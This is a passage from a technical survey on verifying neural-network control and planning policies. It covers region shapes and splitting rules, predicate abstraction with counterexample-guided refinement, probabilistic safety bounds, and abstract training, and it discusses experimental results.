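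Boxes also have the advantage that the fastest methods for analysing a network are designed for them. When using linear bounds, for example, the last step is trivial over a box but requires a linear program over a general polyhedron. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) states its bounds for faces in any direction but uses boxes.

Choosing directions by hand takes some insight into the task. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2022) instead computes them from the network's weights. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and a matrix C holds the directions of the input region's faces, the method uses the directions C W⁺, where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W. It adds directions for the limits that each ReLU imposes, then discards directions that are nearly parallel to others.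 It always starts from the initial box and bounds several steps at once, to avoid analysing the network over awkward polyhedra.

The experiments used linear systems with policies that output a continuous control signal. For a quadrotor with six state variables, the enclosures were still tight after 12 steps, and the method solved 426 optimisation problems in 214 seconds. Another method, ReachLP, solved 12 problems per step and took 19 seconds when simulations guided its splitting, but its enclosures were looser. When ReachLP split the states uniformly, it had not finished after 27 hours, so where it split affected its running time far more than the number of faces did.

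### Splitting by probability spread

For policies that sample their actions, Bacci and Parker split regions until the policy behaves almost uniformly in each. They define a region's spread as the width of its widest probability interval:

spread = highest value, over actions a, of: upper bound on P(a) - lower bound on P(a)

The user sets a threshold, and the method processes each region as follows:

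1. Pick 1,000 random points in the region and run the network on each.
2. If the sampled probabilities of some action already differ by more than the threshold, go straight to step 4.
3. Otherwise, use MILP to bound the probabilities over the whole region. If the spread is within the threshold, accept the region and stop.
4. Choose a direction from the template and a point along it, cut the region in two there, and return to step 1 with each piece.

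A large region usually needs several cuts, and a few network runs are enough to detect this. Sampling therefore saves time, because only regions that look uniform need MILP.

Sampling cannot make the result unsound, because it can lead the method to split a region but never to accept one, and the two pieces of a split still cover the original region. The notched network's left score, for example, drops between 1.904 and 1.906. If the network picks its actions at random, its probability of going left drops there from 0.62 to 0.38. About one time in seven, 1,000 random points in [1, 2] all miss the notch. The MILP covers every state, so it still finds the drop, and the method splits the region. Sampling was unsafe in the mountain car study because that study used the sampled actions themselves as the action sets.

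Soundness requires the splitting code to be correct, since a gap between two pieces would leave some states unchecked. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) addresses this for VeRAPAk, a verifier that keeps a queue of undecided boxes and splits them until it has classified each one or runs out of time.

### Where to cut

To choose a cut, Bacci and Parker take the action with the widest sampled range. For each template direction, they sort the points along that direction and try a cut after each one. A cut is good if the action is likely on the low side and unlikely on the high side. The measure is the cross-entropy, where P is the action's probability at a point and m is the number of points:

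cost = -(1/m) × [sum of log P over the low side + sum of log(1 - P) over the high side]

The method chooses the direction and cut with the lowest cost. Boxes and octagons include the opposite of every direction, so the search also finds cuts where the action is likely on the high side of the cut.

Moving a point from the high side to the low side changes the sum in brackets by log(P/(1 - P)). This is positive, and so lowers the cost, exactly when P is above 0.5. If the probability falls steadily along a direction, the best cut is where it passes 0.5. If it never passes 0.5 within the region, the best cut is at the edge and removes almost nothing. In his thesis, Bacci describes fixing this by first rescaling the sampled probabilities to run from 0 to 1, so that the cut falls where the probability is halfway between the lowest and highest sampled values.

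In the running example with sampled actions, the probability of going left over the region [-1, 2] is 0.378 up to x = 0, then rises to 0.622 at x = 1 and stays there. The spread of 0.245 exceeds the threshold of 0.1, so the method cuts the region at x = 0.5, where the probability is 0.5. Each half has a spread of about 0.12, which is still too wide. With rescaling, the next cuts fall near x = 0.25 and x = 0.75. The method accepts all four resulting regions because their spreads are about 0.06.

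If nearly all the sampled probabilities are similar, the few unusual ones have little influence on the cost, so the method sorts the probabilities into bins and weights each point according to how many share its bin. It also sets a minimum slice size, relative to the region's width in the chosen direction, because a curved boundary that no template direction fits could otherwise produce a long series of extremely thin slices.

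The rule can miss useful splits because it considers only the policy. On [1, 2], the probability of going right is 0.378 everywhere, so the spread is 0 and the rule does not split the region. The whole region therefore keeps a one-step failure bound of 0.378, even though only states above 1.5 can fail in one step. Katz and colleagues avoided this problem in their aircraft study by also splitting cells according to where their outcomes led.

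A small spread also gives less control over long runs than Bacci's thesis suggests. If the spread at each step is below φ, the range of probabilities for a path of k steps is below kφ, a limit that grows with the horizon. The thesis incorrectly gives the limit as φ to the power k. For example, if the probability of an action lies between 0.5 and 0.6 at each of two steps, the probability of taking it twice lies between 0.25 and 0.36. That range is 0.11 wide, but the thesis's limit would be about 0.01.

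### How the shapes performed

Bacci and Parker tested the method on three tasks. Each policy had two hidden layers, with 32 units per layer for the bouncing ball task and 64 for the other two.

- **Bouncing ball, 20 steps.** The ball starts at a height between 5 and 9, and it must never stop bouncing. In the small start region its speed is between -0.1 and 0, and in the large one it is between -1 and 1.
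- **Cruise control, 7 steps.** The gap starts between 3 and 10 metres, and the policy's car travels at 26 to 32 metres per second behind a car travelling at 28. The cars must not collide.
- **Inverted pendulum, 6 steps.** The angle and angular velocity start between -0.05 and 0.05. The policy can push left, push right or do nothing, and the pendulum must stay where it can still recover.

They ran most settings with and without a shortcut called the containment check. If a successor lies entirely inside a region that the method has already visited, the check merges it into that region instead of analysing it separately. The table gives the number of regions in the interval MDP, the bound on the probability of failure and the running time in minutes.

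| Task | Threshold | Shape | Regions, merged | Bound, merged | Time, merged | Regions, unmerged | Bound, unmerged | Time, unmerged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, small start | 0.1 | boxes | 411 | 0 | 1 | - | - | - |
| Ball, small start | 0.1 | octagons | 484 | 0 | 2 | - | - | - |
| Ball, large start | 0.1 | boxes | 7,796 | 0.63 | 30 | 23,337 | 0.006 | 91 |
| Ball, large start | 0.1 | octagons | 6,273 | 0 | 33 | 16,837 | 0 | 111 |
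| Cruise control | 0.5 | boxes | 3,776 | 0.62 | 29 | 8,395 | 0.17 | 64 |
| Cruise control | 0.5 | octagons | 3,063 | 0.12 | 30 | 5,895 | 0.12 | 52 |
| Cruise control | 0.5 | custom | 4,045 | 0.53 | 34 | 6,178 | 0.16 | 48 |
| Cruise control | 0.33 | boxes | 10,702 | 0.084 | 85 | 24,184 | 0.040 | 176 |
| Cruise control | 0.33 | octagons | 6,394 | 0.078 | 60 | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 |
| Cruise control | 0.33 | custom | 9,234 | 0.47 | 70 | 14,626 | 0.038 | 113 |
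| Pendulum | 0.5 | boxes | 14,726 | 0.057 | 71 | 16,695 | 0.057 | 69 |

With merging, octagons give much tighter bounds than boxes. For the ball's large start region, the analysis with octagons proves that the policy cannot fail within 20 steps, while with boxes it only shows that the probability of failure is at most 0.63. For cruise control at a threshold of 0.5, the bound is 0.12 with octagons and 0.62 with boxes.

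Most of the difference between boxes and octagons disappears without merging. The bound from boxes falls from 0.63 to 0.006 for the ball and from 0.62 to 0.17 for cruise control. So the very high bounds come from combining boxes with merging, and boxes alone are only moderately worse than octagons.

Merging a newer region into an older one that contains it is sound because the older region's failure bound applies to every state in the newer one. But that bound covers the worst state in the older region, which may be much more dangerous than any state in the newer one. In the running example, a run in [1, 1.25] cannot fail in one step. If the verifier merges this region into [1, 2], its one-step bound becomes 0.378. The bounds for all regions that lead to it then include some of this overestimate.

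In the ball experiment, some boxes grew large enough to contain most of the other states the method visited, and they eventually overlapped the unsafe set. The spread rule didn't split these boxes because the policy behaved uniformly inside them.

The custom templates for cruise control show the same effect. Bacci sampled the state space and chose directions that followed the boundaries between the policy's actions. Covering one piece of the state space took only 25 regions with these templates, compared with 334 ordinary octagons or 450 boxes. Yet with merging, the custom templates gave a failure bound of 0.47 at a threshold of 0.33, compared with 0.078 for octagons. Bacci and Parker hypothesize that the custom regions cover large areas and eventually overlap the unsafe set. Bacci adds that they act as sinks, absorbing smaller regions around them. If a sink touches an unsafe state, its high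 failure bound spreads back through the whole model.

The unmerged results support this explanation, because the custom templates' bound of 0.038 is close to the octagons' 0.031. The custom templates were also the fastest, taking 113 minutes compared with 152 for octagons and 176 for boxes. Bacci and Parker conclude that custom templates improved neither time nor precision on this task, but their conclusion overlooks the shorter running times without merging.

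If the policy is the same in every cruise control row, as it appears to be, the lowest bound on the crash probability, 0.031, applies to all of them. The bound of 0.62 is then at least 20 times too high. The horizon of seven steps is also very short, covering only 0.7 seconds if a step lasts 0.1 seconds, as in the earlier version of this task. A car that starts from the smallest gap at the highest speed and neither brakes nor accelerates closes 2.8 of the 3 metres in that time.

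The pendulum was the hardest task. The analysis exceeded the three-hour limit at six steps with octagons and at seven with boxes. Merging did not loosen the bound, probably because the regions were small. The run took 71 minutes with merging and 69 without it, although Bacci and Parker say merging could reduce the running time here.

### Rules that look beyond the policy

One way to fix the spread rule, which Bacci suggests, is to split a region when the upper and lower bounds on its failure probability are far apart. This would target the large regions next to the unsafe set.

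Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, go further and ask why a region is undecided. They distinguish two cases:

- A mixed region contains both states that satisfy the safety claim and states that violate it. No analysis can settle it as a whole, however precise, so the cut should follow the boundary between the two kinds of state.
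- A loose region contains only one kind, but its enclosure is too wide to prove this. Any cut that tightens the enclosure will help.

In the modified running example, where the input is p - q, a region that contains p - q = 2 in its interior is mixed. The box around the diagonal strip produced a false alarm because the enclosure was loose.

Their method runs simulations that take little compute and fits a statistical model to them to predict where the safety boundary lies. It splits mixed regions at the predicted boundary and loose regions along the state variable that most changes the controller's actions. They tested it on controllers that take camera images as input, with a trained image generator in place of the camera, so the proofs apply to the generator's images rather than the real ones. On a cart-pole task with four state variables, their splitting rule left 8.18% of the starting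 states undecided when time ran out, compared with 21.88% when every variable was cut in half.

For controllers that read the state directly, Geng and colleagues consider it reasonable to split a region along its widest variable. ReluVal, the verifier from the mountain car study, improves on this rule by multiplying each variable's width by the output's sensitivity to that variable, then splitting along the variable with the largest product.

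The CLIPPER tool of Akinwande and colleagues can split the range of a state variable at any time step, or split a single ReLU into its active and inactive cases. They prove that splitting a state variable never loosens their enclosure of the environment's equations, provided that both pieces keep the same slopes for their linear bounds. With interval MDPs, however, Gracia and Lahijanian noted that finer cells can give worse bounds, so a user should keep the best bound found so far.

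### A few large regions or many small ones

The choice of shape depends on the network analysis, because MILP handles any polyhedron but is slow, whereas the faster methods work best on small boxes. On [1, 2] in the running example, one MILP query replaces two much faster interval queries, one for each half.

In Bacci's thesis, the MILP method took about 0.3 seconds per region for the pendulum, including the time to build the model. MOSAIC, which used boxes and bounds that take less computation, took less than 0.02 seconds per region on a similar pendulum. As a rough estimate, MILP is worthwhile only if it reduces the number of regions by a factor of about 15.

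The custom template reduced the number of regions by a factor of 18 on the piece of state space that Bacci illustrates, but by a factor of only 1.7 over the whole unmerged cruise control analysis. MILP's tighter bounds also reduce the number of regions, but the published experiments do not compare MILP with bounds that take less computation on the same sampling policy, so the total saving is unknown.

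Following the policy's boundaries exactly is usually a poor choice. Marzari and colleagues report that methods that compute the exact set of states leading to an unsafe action often produce so many fragments that they run out of memory. On a vertical collision-avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while PREMAP, which approximates the set using linear bounds, covered 90.8% of it in 12.8 seconds.

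For a problem with few state variables, boxes with fast bounds are a sensible starting point, with MILP as a fallback. The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which makes this approach less attractive for larger states. Extra directions are most useful when safety depends on a combination of variables, such as the gap between two cars, and a few well-chosen ones can take less computation than a full octagon. Merging saves time, but if it produces a high bound, the user should repeat the analysis without merging before attributing the bound to the policy.

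## How are regions defined by logical conditions used for planning policies?

Planning problems such as stacking blocks or loading a truck have states made up of whole numbers, such as the position of each block or the number of packages on board. In *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2022), Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann verify network policies for such problems using policy predicate abstraction. This method starts from a list of linear conditions on the state, called predicates. Two states belong to the same region if they satisfy the same conditions.

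With the conditions x ≥ 0.5 and x > 2, the running example has three regions: x below 0.5, x from 0.5 to 2, and x above 2. The fourth combination of truth values is empty, because no x is both below 0.5 and above 2. In general, k conditions give up to 2^k regions. If every condition compares one variable with a constant, the regions are boxes. Each condition splits the whole state space, whereas geometric splitting usually splits one region at a time.

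### Transitions that the policy can take

In the planning model, each action has one or more rules. A rule has a guard, a condition that must hold for the rule to apply, and an update, which gives the next state. If several rules for the same action apply in one state, any one of them may be applied. This represents moves that sometimes fail. A policy counts as safe only if no sequence of outcomes leads to an unsafe state. If the policy picks an action with no applicable rule, the run stops.

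Region A leads to region B through action a if at least one state s meets all of these conditions:

- s lies in A
- the policy picks a at s
- the guard of some rule for a holds at s
- that rule's update takes s to a state in B

By the safety proposition, the policy is safe for all time if no chain of such transitions leads from a region that contains a start state to a region that contains an unsafe state. The proof uses the same induction as for other regions, since every real step has a matching transition.

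An SMT solver checks the four conditions together. As with the MILP problems for template polyhedra, this is tighter than applying each possible action to the whole region. Take the running example with the single condition x > 2, which gives only two regions. To find out whether moving right can take a run from the safe region to the unsafe one, the solver looks for a solution to these constraints:

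- x ≤ 2
- h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(x - 1), score(left) = h1 - h2 and score(right) = 0.5
- score(right) > score(left)
- x' = x + 0.5
- x' > 2

The last two constraints force x above 1.5, where the left score is 1, so there is no solution. Moving left cannot increase x either, so one condition is enough to prove that a run starting at or below 2 stays there. Ordinary predicate abstraction omits the network, so it would find the solution x = 1.75, which is a false alarm.

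Vinzent and colleagues' example of this test also uses strict inequalities between the scores for every action. When actions tie for the highest score, none of them passes the test, so the abstraction omits the action the policy really takes. In the running example, it would omit the move left from 0.5. Exact ties are unlikely in a trained network with whole-number inputs, but a sound test has to allow for them, as the MILP constraint of Bacci and colleagues does.

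Each transition corresponds to a real step from some state, so false alarms arise only when the verifier chains transitions together. One transition may enter a region at one state, while the next starts from a different state in the same region.

### Cheaper tests

The full test is slow because of the ReLUs, and the verifier has to run it many times. In principle, any region could follow any other, so the verifier searches through combinations of true and false conditions for the next state. It skips impossible combinations, such as x ≥ 3 being true while x ≥ 2 is false.

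Vinzent and colleagues then try to rule out transitions by checking only some of the constraints. If any of these simpler tests fails, the full test must fail too:

- Is there a step from A to B through this rule, ignoring the network?
- Does the guard hold anywhere in A?
- Does the policy pick the action anywhere in A?
- Does the policy pick the action anywhere in A where the guard holds?

The two tests that leave out the network never slowed the method down, so the experiments always used them. The other two sometimes took more time than they saved, and the main experiments did not use them.

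Another shortcut treats the integer variables as real numbers, so the verifier can use Marabou, an SMT solver built for neural networks, instead of the general-purpose solver Z3. If no real-valued solution exists, no integer solution exists either, and the verifier can discard the transition.

If Marabou finds a solution with fractional values for whole-number variables, the transition may still be impossible. Suppose x in the notched version of the running example can take only multiples of 0.5, and write n = 2x so that n is a whole number. A query checking whether the policy ever goes right for n between 2 and 4 can return n = 3.81, which lies in the notch but is not a possible state. The verifier then branches, running the same query once with n ≤ 3 and once with n ≥ 4. Neither branch contains the notch, so the policy never goes right for any whole-number n between 2 and 4.

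This branch and bound procedure gives an exact answer without using Z3 for the network. Two other versions pass the unresolved cases to Z3, one of them after using Marabou's bounds to fix the stable ReLUs. A fifth version keeps every transition that has a real-valued solution, which is sound but less precise. In the experiments, Z3 alone almost never finished. Branch and bound was the fastest exact version and only slightly slower than the fifth version.

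### What the first experiments proved

The policies had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units each, and Vinzent and colleagues trained them with deep Q-learning on four kinds of problem:

- **Racetrack.** A car must not hit a wall. There are 1,000 possible start states.
- **Blocksworld.** The policy rearranges 6 or 8 blocks, and the number of blocks on the table must not exceed a limit. Moves can fail, and each failure raises the cost of moving that block.
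- **8-puzzle.** The policy slides tiles, which must stay out of certain positions. Moves can fail here too.
- **Transport.** A truck delivers packages across a bridge and must not be too heavily loaded while crossing.

The conditions came from a hand-written scheme. Each condition compared one variable with a constant, and the researchers added conditions until every state had its own region. Each run could use up to 12 hours and 4 GB of memory.

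In Blocksworld, the method proved every start region safe once the list included all the conditions except those on costs. With 6 blocks, those conditions made up about 40% of the full list, so the abstraction was much coarser than the real state space. In the 8-puzzle, the method proved 4,839 of 4,900 start regions safe. In Racetrack, it proved nothing until the abstraction was so fine that every state had its own region.

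Verification was usually fastest with a medium-sized list of conditions. Short lists give large regions, where the network is hard to analyse, and long lists give too many regions. With longer lists, verifying the policy was often faster than verifying the planning problem without a policy, because a fixed policy reaches far fewer states.

Vinzent and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods. Explicit enumeration, which runs the policy from every start state and follows every outcome, checked each Racetrack policy in under a second but ran out of memory on everything else. Bounded model checking writes out all the steps up to some length as one formula, with a copy of the network for each step, and uses a solver to search for an unsafe run. It found three-step crashes in Racetrack in 37 to 317 seconds, and one- or two-step failures for some of the 8-puzzle and Transport policies,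 but it never got past six steps for Blocksworld.

Mazouni and colleagues object that the abstraction requires access to the network's weights, a formal model of the planning problem and a hand-written list of conditions, and that most of the shortcuts work only for ReLU networks. The hand-written list was the most serious practical limitation, because a list that was too short or too long could make a run infeasible. A follow-up paper had already removed the need for one by the time their review appeared in December 2023.

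### Learning conditions from false alarms

In *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2023), Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann generate the list of conditions automatically with counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a standard technique from program verification. The list starts empty, so all states form one region. The verifier looks for an abstract path from a start region to an unsafe one and checks whether a real run can follow it. If one can, the policy is unsafe. Otherwise, the verifier adds conditions that help exclude that path and searches again.

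An abstract path can be false for two reasons. The environment may not allow that sequence of steps from any start state, whatever the policy does. Or the environment allows it, but the network picks a different action at some step.

The verifier first checks whether the environment allows the sequence, because this check is fast and doesn't involve the network. If the sequence is impossible, the verifier finds the condition that fails and traces it back through the earlier steps. For example, x can be at least 0.75 after a move right only if x is at least 0.25 before it. Adding both conditions to the abstraction separates the states that can make this move from those that can't.

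If the environment allows the sequence, the solver returns a concrete run, and the verifier evaluates the network on each state in that run. Suppose the network deviates from the abstract path at state s. The abstraction included this transition because the network picks the required action in another state of the same region, called the witness w. Witness splitting adds conditions that separate s from w. For each variable on which the two states differ, it splits the variable's range at its value in w. It then traces these conditions back as well.

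A small version of the running example shows both kinds of false alarm. In this version, x takes only multiples of 0.25 between -1 and 3, every run starts at 0, and x ≥ 0.75 is unsafe. The real run alternates between 0 and 0.5, so it is safe.

1. With no conditions, the only region contains both the start state and unsafe states. The start state itself is safe, so the verifier adds x ≥ 0.75.
2. The region below 0.75 now leads to the unsafe region, because the policy moves right from 0.25. But one move right from the start reaches only 0.5. The environment rules out this path, and the verifier adds x ≥ 0.25.
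3. A path with two moves right remains. The environment allows it, since 0 leads to 0.5 and then to 1. But at 0.5 the network picks left. The witness is 0.25, where it picks right. Witness splitting adds x > 0.25 and, traced back one step, x > -0.25.
4. The states 0, 0.25 and 0.5 are now in separate regions. From 0 the policy can only reach 0.5, and from there only 0, so no unsafe path remains.

Vinzent and colleagues prove that this procedure always ends with the right answer, because every refinement separates at least two states that were previously in the same region and there are only finitely many states. The verifier tests only one concrete run for each abstract path, which avoids a formula with a copy of the network for every step. The guarantee still holds because, if that run is false but another is real, the verifier will find the real one after further refinement.

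The proof requires a finite number of states. If x in the example could be any real number, the policy would still switch at 0.5, but every witness would lie below 0.5. The verifier could cut at 0.4, then 0.45, then 0.49, and so on forever without separating 0.5 from all the states where the policy goes right.

They also tried a simpler rule, which separates s from every other state instead of from the witness. It was faster on 11 problems, mostly easy ones, but solved three fewer than witness splitting. A search rule that first explores regions resembling the unsafe condition had a larger effect. Without it, witness splitting solved 13 of the 27 problems instead of 20.

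Of those 20 policies, 14 were safe and 6 unsafe. The table gives some of the results, with the best time for nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker. Only some of the policies receive the costs of moves as inputs.

| Problem | Units per layer | Result | Conditions | Rounds | Rounds caused by the network | Time | Best nuXmv time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, no cost inputs | 16 | safe | 19 | 10 | 3 | 9 s | none |
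| 8 blocks, no cost inputs | 16 | safe | 64 | 32 | 7 | 8.1 h | none |
| 8-puzzle, no cost inputs | 64 | safe | 128 | 66 | 12 | 11.7 h | none |
| 8-puzzle, no cost inputs | 16 | unsafe | 50 | 26 | 18 | 281 s | 17 s |
| 8 blocks, cost inputs | 16 | unsafe | 63 | 13 | 8 | 169 s | 8 s |
| Transport | 16 | unsafe | 16 | 4 | 3 | 1.3 s | 246 s |

nuXmv never proved a policy safe within the time limit, although most of its methods can do so in principle. On the unsafe policies the result was mixed. It was 10 to 22 times faster on the three Blocksworld and 8-puzzle policies, and 11 to 190 times slower on the three Transport policies. All the failures took at most four steps, so bounded model checking is a sensible first attempt when a policy might be unsafe.

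### Choosing better conditions

Witness splitting cuts along every variable on which the two states differ, even if most of them have no effect on the network's decision. In *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (2023), Vinzent, Wu and colleagues try to find the variables that do affect it. Starting from the witness, they let a group of variables vary by up to a given fraction of the distance towards s and use Marabou to check whether the network's choice can change. If it cannot, those variables are irrelevant at that distance. A binary search finds the smallest distance at which some variable becomes relevant, and the verifier cuts only along the relevant variables. They also tried cutting at other points, such as halfway between the two states.

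They tested seven strategies on 18 problems, with ten random seeds each. At least one strategy solved 16 of the problems. Selecting relevant variables was fastest on average for seven of these, cutting along all variables was fastest for five, and cutting only along the variable that most influenced the scores was fastest for three. Choosing variables and cutting points at random was fastest for the remaining one. On nine of the problems, the random strategy's average time was of the same order of magnitude as the best.

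The selective strategy added fewer conditions for each false alarm caused by the network, but it needed more rounds, so the final lists were about the same length. Times also varied widely between seeds, because each refinement depends on which witness the solver returns. Vinzent and colleagues call the results inconclusive and suspect the problems were too small to show a difference.

### Policies that are safe because they stop

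The early experiments let the network pick actions that cannot be carried out. If a policy tries to slide a tile into a wall, for example, the run ends and can no longer become unsafe. In practice, programmers usually filter out such actions, so the policy takes the highest-scoring action that can be carried out. *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent and Hoffmann, 2024) extends the abstraction to filtered policies.

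The filter makes the SMT test harder. Without it, action a wins if its score is higher than every other action's score. With it, each comparison becomes a choice:

score(a) > score(b), or action b is not applicable

Action b is inapplicable only if each of its rules has at least one guard condition that fails. If b has four rules with three guard conditions each, listing every combination of failures gives 3^4 = 81 cases. The improved test instead adds one constraint for each rule, requiring that either a's score is higher or one of that rule's three conditions fails. Together, these four constraints are equivalent to the full list. The verifier then deletes any alternatives in them that cannot hold in the current region.

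Together, the improvements made the method up to about 1,000 times faster. For one 4-block policy, the time fell from 11.5 hours to 40 seconds. Filtering still made verification harder in Blocksworld, where the method solved four fewer problems for filtered policies than for unfiltered ones.

In the 8-puzzle, one policy with 32 units per layer was safe without the filter only because it got stuck, and it was unsafe with the filter. The 64-unit version, which the 2023 experiments had also proved safe, was unsafe with the filter too. The earlier proofs were correct, but they applied to policies that stop when they pick an impossible move.

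Vinzent and Hoffmann also change the safety claim so that a run ends when it reaches the goal, since a failure after that point does not matter. This made no difference to the results for these policies. The changed claim still does not require a policy to reach the goal, and the 8-puzzle policies apparently never do. For this reason, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues left the 8-puzzle out of their 2024 experiments in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*. The 4,839 start regions proved safe in 2022 are therefore evidence of how well the verifier works, but they do not show that any of the policies could solve the puzzle safely.

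Jain and colleagues replace the network with a set of decision trees trained to imitate it, and Marabou with a solver designed for trees. The rest of the method stays the same, because it only needs a solver that can check individual transitions. In their experiments, the trees performed about as well as the networks and were typically orders of magnitude faster to verify. Jain and colleagues also applied the abstraction to a robot with real-valued sensor readings, for both trees and networks, although the proof that refinement always terminates does not cover this case.

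### Failure probabilities over unlimited time

The planning methods so far ignore how likely each outcome of a move is. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) adds these probabilities. The policy still picks the highest-scoring action, but each rule has several possible updates with known probabilities. If more than one rule applies, an imagined adversary picks the worst. The policy is safe if, from every start state and against every adversary, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most a chosen limit.

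The work on planning policies has no time horizon, unlike the work on sampled actions and aircraft. A bound over unlimited time can still be below 1, because a planning run may stop or settle into a safe part of the state space.

A transition now leads from a region to a list of regions, one for each random update. The transition exists only if a single state, at which the policy picks the action, produces the whole list. With the same regions, this abstraction is therefore at least as tight as the aircraft calculation of Katz and colleagues, which lets each outcome go to its worst cell independently. The probabilistic abstraction took only slightly longer to compute than the earlier kind.

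Refinement becomes much more complicated, because one path is no longer enough to show that a policy is unsafe. A counterexample is a set of failing paths whose probabilities add up to more than the limit. It can be a false alarm for four reasons:

- **A path is impossible in the environment.** No start state allows that sequence of steps.
- **A path is impossible under the policy.** The environment allows the steps, but the network picks a different action.
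- **The paths need different start states.** Each is possible, but even ignoring the network, no single start state allows enough of them.
- **The network separates the paths.** They could share a start state if the policy were ignored, but not with the actions that the network picks.

Suppose the limit on failure probability is 0.2 and a start region contains two states. One failing path has probability 0.10 and is possible only from the first state, and another has probability 0.15 and is possible only from the second. The abstraction adds the two probabilities and gets 0.25, which exceeds the limit, although neither state has a failure probability above 0.15. Adding a condition that separates the two start states fixes this.

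The algorithm starts with the unsafe condition as its only predicate and repeats these steps:

1. Find the start region and adversary with the highest failure probability in the abstraction. If this probability is within the limit, the policy is safe.
2. Otherwise, collect failing paths from the most probable to the least. If the environment rules one out, add conditions and return to step 1.
3. When the paths add up to more than the limit, compute the highest total that a single start state can have, still ignoring the network. If this is too low, collect more paths. If the uncollected paths could not make up the difference, split the start region and return to step 1.
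4. Take the paths that give this highest total and check each one against the network. If the network rules one out, use witness splitting and return to step 1.
5. Check whether all these paths are possible from one start state under the network's choices. If so, the policy is unsafe. If not, split the start region and return to step 1.

Step 5 can miss a real counterexample, because it tests only one set of paths and another set might also exceed the limit. A miss only causes an unnecessary refinement of the abstraction. Because there can be infinitely many failing paths, the search stops collecting them once it reaches paths with a probability below 0.00001, provided it already has enough to exceed the limit. Vinzent and colleagues prove that the algorithm terminates, again assuming a finite number of states, and that both of its possible answers are correct.

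A second version finds bounds without a limit chosen in advance. The abstraction gives an upper bound on the true failure probability from the worst start state, and real failing paths give a lower bound. The algorithm raises the limit when it finds the policy unsafe and lowers it when it finds the policy safe, in steps of 0.05, and keeps the conditions it has already learned. It stops when the two bounds are at most 0.05 apart.

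The experiments used versions of Blocksworld, the 8-puzzle and Transport in which accidents are part of the problem. Blocks sometimes fall onto the table, tiles sometimes slide into unsafe positions, and a truck with more than one package sometimes drops one. These are some of the results:

| Problem | Units per layer | Filter | Lower bound | Upper bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, no cost inputs | 16 | no | 0.37 | 0.41 | 18 s |
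| 4 blocks, no cost inputs | 32 | no | 0.25 | 0.27 | 33 s |
| 4 blocks, no cost inputs | 64 | no | 0.17 | 0.19 | 2.1 h |
| 4 blocks, no cost inputs | 16 | yes | 0.41 | 0.65 | limit reached |
| 4 blocks, cost inputs | 32 | no | 0.27 | 0.28 | 19 min |
| 6 blocks, no cost inputs | 32 | no | 0.27 | 0.30 | 4.0 h |
| 8 blocks, no cost inputs | 32 | no | 0.95 | 1 | 8.7 h |
| 8-puzzle, no cost inputs | 64 | yes | 0.95 | 1 | 2.7 h |
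| Transport, all four cases | 16 or 32 | both | 0.10 | 1 | limit reached |

The algorithm finished on 16 of 32 problems. The bounds were tight enough to rank the three unfiltered 4-block policies without cost inputs, with larger networks failing less often. But in 10 of the 16 finished cases, the policy fails with a probability of at least 0.95, and the lowest upper bound in any case was 0.19. The experiments therefore show that the method can measure large risks accurately, but not that it can certify small ones, which would usually be the aim for a policy in use.

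Ten of the 16 unfinished cases ended with bounds of 0.10 and 1, a range too wide to be very informative. Analysing counterexamples was often the bottleneck. In eight cases the algorithm had to collect on the order of 10,000 paths or more, because each path had a very low probability. Filtered policies were particularly difficult, and 9 of 13 runs reached the time or memory limit.

Searching for bounds often took about as long as checking a single limit. For one 4-block policy, a direct check of a 0.5 limit took 399 seconds, while the search took 1,145 seconds to reach the same conclusion. For another, the direct check ran out of time or memory, but the search succeeded in 2,056 seconds.

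Vinzent and colleagues also tried five established probabilistic model checkers: Storm, PRISM, Modest, ePMC and PET. None accepts a neural network, so they translated each network into the tools' own modelling languages. Three of the tools do not support real-valued variables, so for these they had to round the network's internal values, and the translated policy may differ slightly from the original. The tools ran out of time or memory on every problem except an unfiltered 6-block policy with 16 units per layer, which Storm solved in 180 seconds and the new algorithm solved in less than 80. The comparison shows that translating a network for a general-purpose tool works badly. The other methods for neural policies handle continuous states and fixed horizons and could not run on these problems, so the comparison does not rank the algorithm against them.

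## What if the network is trained with regions in mind?

The methods so far verify a finished network without changing it. A team that trains its own policy can make the later proof easier. The team can give the network a whole region as input, so that every state in the region gets the same action. Or it can keep the ordinary input and penalise the network during training when a verifier's bounds on the network's behaviour are too wide.

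### Networks whose input is a box

*Learning on Abstract Domains* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) divides the range of each state variable into fixed-width intervals, which cuts the state space into a grid of boxes. The network has two inputs per variable, one for each end of the box's interval. At every step of training, the program finds the box that contains the current state, feeds the end points to the network and applies the chosen action to the real state. The rest of the learning algorithm stays the same. Zhang calls this abstract training in *Abstraction-Based Training and Verification of Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*.

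A verifier runs the network once to find the policy's action anywhere in a box. It needs no bound propagation, and the scores are exact for any network size and activation function.

Suppose the network in the running example receives the ends of a box of width 1 and uses their midpoint in place of x. For the box [1, 2), the midpoint is 1.5, so the left score is exactly 1 and the policy goes left from every state in the box. Interval propagation on the original network could only show that the score was between 0 and 2.

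The drawback is coarser control. The box [0, 1) has its midpoint at 0.5, where the scores tie, so the policy now goes left from the whole box, while the original policy went right from states below 0.5. A run from 0.25 therefore moves to -0.25 instead of 0.75. This is harmless if only states above 2 are unsafe. But if states below 0 were unsafe too, the original policy would be safe from every start in [0, 2] and the new one would not. Boxes half as wide would restore the original behaviour.

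On a grid of equal boxes, the upper end of an interval is always the lower end plus a constant, so including it as a second input adds no information. In effect, the network receives a rounded state. Bak and Tran rounded the inputs of the ACAS Xu networks in much the same way, but those networks were trained on unrounded states.

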